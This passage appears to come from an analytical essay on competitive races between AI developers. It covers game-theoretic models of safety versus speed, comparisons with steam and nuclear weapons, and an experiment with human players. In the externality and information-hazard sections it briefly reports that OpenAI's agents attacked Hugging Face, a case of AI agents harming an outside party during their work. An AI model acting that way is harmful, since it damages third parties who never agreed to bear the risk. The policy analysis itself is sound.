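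Olson's criticism applies more to the popular image of steam than to its history, which was grim. Her point about going rogue is sound. She prefers to compare AI with the internet, which raised similar problems of privacy, surveillance and concentrated power. The internet is a better comparison in one important respect, because software, like an AI model, can spread around the world in hours. But the internet does not pursue goals of its own, so it is no better than steam as a precedent for loss of control.

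### The nuclear comparison

Those who fear catastrophe often compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. On the same tests, the comparison comes out as follows:

| | Steam boilers | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single disaster | Nearly 2,000 deaths | Possibly hundreds of millions of deaths | Disputed, possibly as bad |
| Learning from failure | Yes | From near misses, but not from a nuclear war | From limited failures |
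| Easy to copy | No | No | Yes, for anyone who has the weights |
| Pursues goals | No | No | Agents do |
| Helps to design its successors | No | No | Increasingly |
| Understood at the start | Poorly | The physics, yes | Poorly |

Nuclear weapons are the better precedent for rivalry between states, since governments built them despite the danger to themselves because they feared an enemy would have them first. They are a poor precedent for rivalry between companies, because a government can keep a warhead in storage for decades and still get what it wants from it, while an AI company earns money only when people use its models. In this respect, a frontier developer is much more like a steamboat owner, who lost money whenever the boat stood idle.

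The danger of nuclear weapons was also more obvious than the danger of AI is now. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what a nuclear weapon could do, which gave even bitter enemies a shared reason for caution. Companies and governments still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster, so some of them may see no reason for caution.

Caution also shaped nuclear command systems. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that engineers helped avert catastrophe by using conservative techniques and keeping software out of the most critical functions. They could do this because they weren't at risk of losing users to a more convenient early-warning system. AI developers have less room for such restraint because they win customers by giving their agents more to do.

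## How competition can lead careful developers to take risks

Steamboats became safer per mile while their owners competed for passengers, so competition does not always make companies careless. Whether it does depends on what they are competing for and who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

Companies compete whenever they want the same customers, and they may compete on price, quality or even safety. A race is a narrower kind of competition. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines it as a contest to build a new technology in which the first company to succeed gets the biggest reward. Two bakeries on the same street compete, but they aren't racing, because neither gains much by being the first to sell a new kind of bread. Economists call the extra gain from being first a first-mover advantage. An AI company that is first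 with a new capability may sign up customers who later find it hard to switch, and may get scarce chips and researchers before its rivals do.

A collective action problem among companies can be good for everyone else. In a price war, two petrol stations keep undercutting each other until neither makes much profit, and drivers get cheap petrol. A race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards in response to one another, harms the public as well. Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, thought AI companies could end up in such a race, but could avoid it by keeping to a common standard of care while competing as hard as ever on everything else.

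### What normally keeps products safe

A company that cares only about profit will still make safe products if both it and its customers know how safe they are and the customers are willing to pay for safety. A company with a bad record then loses sales. If customers can't judge the product, courts can make the company pay for the harm it does, and regulators can set a minimum standard. Askell and colleagues use these conditions to explain why drug companies, which also gain by being early to market, do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that the law, regulators and customers make selling an unsafe drug very expensive.

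They give several reasons why this may not work for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developer may not understand it well enough to know the risk. METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that this is still a problem. Regulators have less information than developers, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

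Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault in 2018, pedestrians were among those at risk. Hugging Face was likewise a third party when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A hazard externality is the risk that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer does not take into account. Courts can make the developer take some of it into account, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of damage, its shareholders do not bear the remaining $1.5 trillion.

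Askell and colleagues wrote when there was hardly any law specific to AI. California's law has changed that a little, but no law can make a company pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Their argument also depends on a first-mover advantage, which they admit may be small. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

Competition can also make AI safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market in which several firms, such as travel agencies, pay one provider to use its model. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such errors has lower costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider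 may invest too little, because it does not collect all the gains from its safety work. Tsoy's result is a good reason to expect fewer everyday errors from AI products. It gives little reassurance about disasters, because frontier developers are in the provider's position and the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how two developers who would both prefer to be careful can end up careless. Suppose they are racing for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. Each must decide whether to be careful, without knowing what the other will do.

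- If both are careful, they have even odds of winning and there is a 2% risk of disaster. Each can expect 49 on average (0.98 × 0.5 × 100).
- If only one is careless, it wins 80% of the time, but the risk rises to 12%. The careless developer can expect 70.4 (0.88 × 0.8 × 100) and the careful one 17.6.
- If both are careless, the odds are even again and the risk is 25%. Each can expect 37.5.

A developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. It gets 70.4 instead of 49 if the rival is careful, and 37.5 instead of 17.6 if the rival is careless. Both developers therefore choose to be careless, and each gets 37.5 when they could have had 49 each by being careful. Their odds of winning the race are still even, but the risk of disaster is more than twelve times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to people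 who think a country has to race for artificial general intelligence, and then disputes it.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the argument depends on. The table shows what a developer can expect from being careful or careless in four versions of the game.

| Version | Rival careful: care / carelessness | Rival careless: care / carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 49 / 70.4 | 17.6 / 37.5 |
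| Winner gets 55, loser 45 | 49 / 46.6 | 41.4 / 37.5 |
| Risk of 50% from one careless developer, 70% from two | 49 / 40 | 10 / 15 |
| Original risks, but disaster counts as a loss of 1,000 | 29 / −49.6 | −102.4 / −212.5 |

Splitting the prize more evenly tests the third premise of the argument, that developers expect to lose a lot if they fall behind. When the loser still gets 45, a developer does best by being careful, whatever its rival does. With these risks, a developer facing a careful rival does better by being careless once the winner's share passes about 59.

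To test the second premise, about how dangerous AI is, suppose the risk created by one careless developer rises to 50%. Each developer then prefers to be careful if the other is careful, and careless if the other is careless. Neither is tempted to exploit a careful rival any more, but each may still fear being the only careful one. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) describes this as the difference between the prisoner's dilemma, where people fail to cooperate out of both greed and fear, and the stag hunt, where they fail only out of fear. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

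In this version, the outcome depends on trust. A developer should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that its rival will be careful too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be this kind of game because the race would be so dangerous. If so, greater danger makes cooperation easier, but only if both sides believe in the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is 12% when it is really 50% will behave as in the original game.

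In the original game, a developer loses no more from a disaster than from coming second, which is a strange assumption about a catastrophe. Counting disaster as a loss of 1,000, ten times as bad as the prize is good, tests the fourth premise, that the fear of falling behind leads developers to take less care. With that loss, taking care is best whatever the rival does, and no agreement is necessary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

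Any loss above 214, not just one as large as 1,000, is enough to make care the best choice in every case. If the loss is between about 153 and 214, the game becomes chicken, in which each developer wants to be careless if the other is careful, and careful if the other is careless. Each might then try to convince the other that it will not slow down.

This change is probably the most important, because whether a developer counts the full loss depends on things outside the game. The people who run a company would die in a large enough catastrophe like everyone else, and many of them care about other people. But the company itself can't lose more than it is worth. Optimism can have the same effect as indifference. Suppose a developer counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 but believes that its own carelessness would raise the risk only from 2% to 3%. Against a careful rival, it then expects 47.6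 from carelessness and 29 from care, so it cuts corners and believes this is justified.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, all of which appear in the game. One is trust, or how likely each developer thinks the other is to be careful. The other four are the possible outcomes for a developer. Cooperation becomes more attractive if the outcome of mutual care is better, being the only careful developer is less bad, exploiting a careful rival brings a smaller gain, or mutual carelessness is worse. Liability for accidents, for example, reduces what a careless developer can expect to gain. Askell and colleagues also point out that real developers can choose any degree of care, may misread each other's conduct, and may skimp on safety without realising it. When rivals meet repeatedly, each can reward the other's care and respond to carelessness with carelessness,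 so a game played only once makes cooperation look harder than it often is.

### Racing to the precipice

Whoever sets up the two-developer game has to make up the risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which the teams choose how much risk to take. It was first a technical report and became a journal article in 2016.

Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success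 as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The original two-developer game has an enmity of 1, because a developer gets nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, the least capable team can match the most capable by dropping every precaution while the other keeps them all. If μ is 10, dropping precautions makes little difference.

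Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e × n), or complete safety (s = 1) if that value is greater than 1.

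The calculation is different when every team's capability is public. Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the second team could overtake it with a safety just under 0.6, and would rather have a 60% chance of success than let the leader win. To make the second team give up, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2. The second team could then overtake only by dropping all its precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The leader still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.4.

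Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Disaster usually becomes more likely when there are more teams, and always becomes less likely when there is less enmity between them or when skill matters more. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing, though later models have not always reproduced this result.

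The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one prize and one decisive moment, and safety work never helps a team win, though in practice reliable products may sell better. Each team also makes a single choice, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that no outcome is worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. Teams in the model would take much more care if they thought a disaster was far worse than defeat, as would the developers in the original two-developer game.

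Its most useful result is that two teams with the same skills and technology can face very different risks depending on their enmity, or how much each minds the other's success. A developer that regards its rival as reckless or evil has a reason to take risks it would otherwise refuse, and may think it is being responsible in taking them.

### A race in many rounds

Real developers make many decisions before anyone wins, and they earn money along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round a team can be careful, which costs money, or careless, which makes it s times as fast as a careful team. The teams share a small benefit every round, in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish gets a large prize. A team that is always careless has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team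 that is careless half the time has half that probability. Careless teams may also lose a round's benefit if they are caught.

Han and colleagues assume that teams copy whichever strategy seems to be doing well, rather than calculating the best one. Some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two careless teams share the prize just as two careful teams would, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both teams are therefore better off being careful only if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means the risk p must be above 1 − 1/s. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, p must be above 33%.

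If teams copy whichever approach does better, care spreads only when the risk is much higher. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a careful rival and a careless one. A careful team gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless team gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. On average, the careless team gets three times as much, and gets it sooner. Care therefore does better on average only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% when s is 1.5.

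When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off being careful, but they drift into carelessness. This is the collective action problem again, and here Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78%, the danger keeps teams careful. Below 33%, carelessness is better for the teams and they choose it, so Han and colleagues advise regulators to leave them alone. With five teams instead of two, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because a group of five is more likely to include a careless team that beats the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less carelessness when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

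In a very long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the final prize. Careful strategies do much better because a careless team that suffers a setback loses a long stream of income. When risks are low, teams can even be more cautious than is good for them. AI companies already earn a great deal from their current models, so their situation looks like a long race. But an executive who expects recursive self-improvement to decide the race within a few years will act as if it were short.

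The advice to leave teams alone below 33% is based only on what is better for the teams. They accept a 30% risk of a setback because carelessness makes them faster and the loss is their own. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which careful rivals share the loss, but the model never includes harm to people outside the race. If a careless developer could harm millions of people who have no share in the prize, those people would want it to be careful at a far lower risk, perhaps a fraction of one per cent. For catastrophic risks, the range in which developers choose carelessness against everyone else's interest therefore probably begins close to zero.

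### The race as an experiment

These models make assumptions about how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a similar race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who had made unsafe moves might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but the loser ran no such risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%,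 depending on the group, and a winner's risk was that maximum multiplied by their share of unsafe moves. For example, a winner in the 60% group who played unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's choice among a set of gambles to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later.

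Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe move had a coefficient of about 0.61, meaning it multiplied the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.8. For a player who had just played safe, was roughly level in the race and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing unsafe, that chance would rise to about 65%. In the analysis they had registered in advance, however, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

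The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had made safe moves, the one who was behind was more likely to play unsafe next, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse. The researchers also warn that these figures don't prove that one move caused the next.

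The payoffs complicate the comparison with the two-developer game. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk was between about 13% and 51%. The three groups faced maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, all outside that range. At 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other's choice, as in the version of the game where the outcome depends on trust. Copying a rival is roughly what one would expect in that situation, but the real players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes always playing safe easier to exploit.

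In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the models played unsafely between 17% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% for the human players. One small model they examined closely could recall the rules almost perfectly but correctly said how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. AI players are therefore a poor substitute for a larger experiment with people.

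The human experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of whether competition makes people careless, because every player had a rival and the rivalry was equally strong in every group. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen the faster and better-paid move if they had played alone. Adding a group without rivals, or one in which second place paid nearly as well as first, would have made it a much better test of the fourth premise.

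The stakes were also tiny. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5. Someone who happily risks £2 for a better chance of winning a game may still be very cautious with a company or a country. Companies also have lawyers, boards and employees who may object, and their managers can talk to their rivals within the limits of competition law.

Above all, an unsafe winner could lose only their own money, and could not hurt the loser or anyone outside the game. People might take more care if their carelessness could kill strangers. But a company that keeps the profits while others bear much of the harm has more reason to gamble than these players did. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger, and for catastrophic risks that question matters more than how people respond to a rival's last move.

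## How the number of rivals, secrecy and trust change the race

Economists have built models of AI races, several of them in 2026, that vary the number of serious rivals a developer has, how quickly it learns that one of them has slowed down, and whether it believes what they say about their plans. Nobody can yet test these models against data, but they help identify the conditions that make a race more dangerous.

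### More rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a race in which having more firms makes everyone less safe. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm the losers as well as the winner. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed.

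Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Building AGI is then worth −20 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100), so a firm without rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −60. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect −40 (0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 60). Joining is still better than staying out even if it raises the chance of catastrophe to 70%. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, a catastrophe would affect the firms whether they were in the market or not, so "they may as well participate".

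This could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while building the technology, and why they ask for rules that would bind the whole industry. Another possible explanation is that such rules can hurt competitors. Edison asked for safety rules that would have put his main competitor out of business.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. When there are many, the effect on safety reverses. Restricting the supply of chips could therefore make AGI safer in an industry with many firms and more dangerous in one with few.

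In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, published a year earlier, Polborn (2025) reached a different result about the number of rivals. In that model, players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity, which threatens all their lives if it passes an unknown threshold. The second player creates the danger, but any further players make everyone less reckless. In both models one rival is worse than none, but the models differ on whether five are worse than two. If Polborn's earlier model is right, merging some of today's AI companies would do little good unless only one remained, which would create the monopoly that Carvalho fears.

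### When rivals would stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain why such an agreement is so difficult.

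The model has two firms whose technology advances at a steady rate until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk of this depends only on how advanced the leader is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

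A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue while the proportional gain in profit from further development is greater than the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Suppose another month of development would raise all the firm's future profits by 5%. If the chance of disaster in that month is 3%, continuing multiplies its expected profits by about 1.02 (1.05 × 0.97), so it continues. If the chance is 7%, continuing multiplies them by about 0.98 (1.05 × 0.93), so it stops.

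When both firms are still developing and the danger has reached this level, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see what the other does, both stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice, make the same calculation and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with perfect observation the firms never go past this point. They also prove that the firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, because a monopolist takes some risks for profit too.

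Competition still makes the firms go further, because it increases the gain from continuing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profits grow by 30% per unit of time if its market share is fixed. If the firm also uses better technology to win customers from an equally advanced rival, its profits grow by 80%. The firms may then continue until the hazard rate is 80% instead of 30%.

A firm may take months to find out that its rival has stopped. During that time the firm that stopped loses business, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, no firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes. The more the firms value a safe future, the longer the delay must be for this to happen. In the paper's numerical example, they value it so highly that endless racing can persist only if the average delay is more than about fifteen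 times the expected time to disaster. With shorter delays, the firms do stop eventually. Each would rather stop second, so they may go somewhat too far, but the shorter the delay, the smaller this excess.

These results assume that each firm is sure its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out, and the chance that two sensible firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

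Better detection can at first make stopping harder. Two developers with moderate trust in each other might agree to stop on 1 January, but either could carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes a year, waiting for it means another year of danger, and it is better to stop on the agreed day. If it takes a month, waiting adds little danger, so both are tempted to wait, and if both do, neither stops. If it takes only a day, a developer can stop first at little risk, because its rival will know the next day.

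The same thing happens in the numerical example, where disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average. Suppose a firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. By the paper's formulas, the two can still stop together if news takes three units of time to arrive on average. If it takes one unit, they always race to disaster. If it takes half a unit, stopping first is worthwhile. An inspection system that speeds up news, but not enough to make stopping first worthwhile, could therefore undermine an agreement that rested on trust.

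All this assumes that the danger ends when development does. If finished systems remain dangerous, firms compare the gain from continuing with how fast the danger is growing. They stop when the proportional gain falls below the annual increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the hazard rate and the discount rate (the rate at which firms mark down future profits). Suppose the gain is 5% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and the hazard rate rises by one percentage point a year. At a hazard rate of 10%, the ratio is about 8% (1/12), so the firm stops. At 30%, the ratio is about 3% (1/32), so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since a firm that expects to be ruined soon has little left to protect.

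### Slowing down without stopping

The least realistic part of this model is the assumption that a firm can never restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much, but a developer that pauses for a few months keeps both. Many people also favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

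In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let firms choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than a firm's full speed. Both firms are in danger whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety, even if they have both paused.

To see what the firms do, suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Let safety advance at half of full speed, so that a firm that races makes an extra half-year of progress every year compared with one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, this is worth about 5% a year to each, which is half of the 20% gain minus the 10% loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of its own 20% gain, or 10%. If the hazard of being ahead of safety is constant, these two figures are the limits that matter:

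- Below a hazard of 5% a year, the firms race.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep pace with safety, and both would be better off keeping pace.
- Above 10%, racing for ever no longer makes sense, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The low range of hazards may be the worst for everyone except the firms. At 4% a year, the chance of a disaster within twenty years is about 55%. Yet the firms would reject an agreement to slow down even if they were sure that both would keep it, because they count only their own profits, and the extra 5% a year from racing outweighs a 4% chance of losing them. Better ways of cooperating would therefore not lead them to slow down.

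Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two limits would fall to 2% and 4%. But when safety is too far behind, a leader won't wait for it, because a long pause would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to danger in the meantime. A developer that plans to race now and slow down later may no longer want to slow down when the time comes.

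Secrecy makes pacing harder too. Developers' internal models are more capable than their released ones, so rivals may see only what a developer could do some months ago. If the gap is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a developer racing in secret can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the gap is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the gap.

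### Seeing how far a rival has got

It may be safer for teams to know that a rival has slowed down, but not exactly how capable it is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster can be more likely when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Such knowledge would then be an information hazard, meaning information that does harm by spreading.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace the result about publication to two extreme assumptions. One is that the team with the best performance always wins, however small its lead. In a real race, luck also matters, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will work. Emery and colleagues therefore vary how decisive the race is. A small lead might give a team a 99% chance of winning in a very decisive race, but only 55% in a less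 decisive one.

Publishing teams' capabilities has two opposite effects. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. Teams that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger when even a small lead is likely to decide the race. When a small lead matters less, publication often makes the race safer.

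It is hard to say which case AI is closer to. Several companies sell leading models side by side, so a small lead has not yet decided the race, which favours openness. But some of these companies may be nearly level, and Emery and colleagues expect such companies to cut corners when they learn this. An executive who thinks that recursive self-improvement will make a lead of a few weeks permanent will also treat the race as very decisive, even if it is not.

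The other extreme assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when the losers' systems can cause one too, because teams that are behind tend to take less care and each team relies partly on the others' precautions. It seems more realistic that the losers' systems matter too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have done the same damage if OpenAI had been in third place.

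Emery and colleagues also mention the race for the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The government pressed on, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Better information might have allowed some delay, though perhaps not much, because the project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

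### How much danger racing adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race between AI developers with what the same developers would do under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

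Gan measures the pressure to hurry by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard over the whole period before a developer would accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to offset the cost of receiving all profits a month later. A developer that slows down alone bears the full cost of its delay, but two-thirds of the benefit goes to the other two developers, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75%. The extra 0.5% comes from the hazard externality. Delay also hurts its chances of becoming the market leader, so it requires a further 7.5%. In total, a racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3%, 33 times what the common rule requires.

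The general formula for a racing developer's requirement is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of leading the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader as a prize. Gan uses 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5. With these values, a developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

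The model gives these results:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, if finishing early did not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
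| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. Gan then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. Because the model assumes a fast race, it is not evidence that competition causes one. It can only be used to estimate what a common rule would change if the scenario were right.

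The estimate for the common rule is less useful than it looks, because spending 0.06% of computing power on capability is close to stopping. The developers finish only because their computing power doubles every six months. A rule that delayed AI by at most a year seems much easier to imagine, but would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule with no limit on delay reduces it to about 4%. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, although those estimates were not for a takeoff at full speed.

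In this model, slowing down helps only because developers learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because delay would only add months of exposure to risk.

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more rivals make the race more dangerous, even though Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. If each developer also adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk rose in every case Gan calculated.

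Gan also finds that publishing everything would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every developer published its discoveries about capability immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain from moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, and the developer would have to take into account all the danger its research added. In practice, developers would publish late and leave things out, and publication would help foreign competitors, which Gan's analysis does not include. It would probably help criminals as well, so the finding is a weak argument for publishing dangerous capabilities.

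Restraint by one developer lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a developer's value, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

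Audits have a limited effect if they don't restrict speed. If they made every developer raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, speed would become less dangerous, so developers would race faster and spend all the rest on capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule on speed accompanied the same safety research. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. Audits alone would still bring a very large benefit, and the model leaves out dangerous faults that auditors might find and have the developer fix.

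### What the models take for granted

In all these models, moving faster or further means accepting more danger. This is plausible when safety work needs time or chips that a developer could use for something else. But more capable AI may also be better at safety research, as it already is at proving that software is secure. Gan's calculations assume that developers learn the same amount from a month of safety research whatever AI is available. If they learned much more with stronger AI, the safest plan might be to advance quickly to a certain level and pause there.

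Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how dangerous the technology is at each stage. Real developers disagree about the danger. If further development would raise profits by 5%, and one developer estimates the hazard at 7% while its rival estimates 3%, the rival will continue. The more worried developer then has little reason to stop alone. In Polborn's earlier model, too, the most reckless player determines how far everyone can go.

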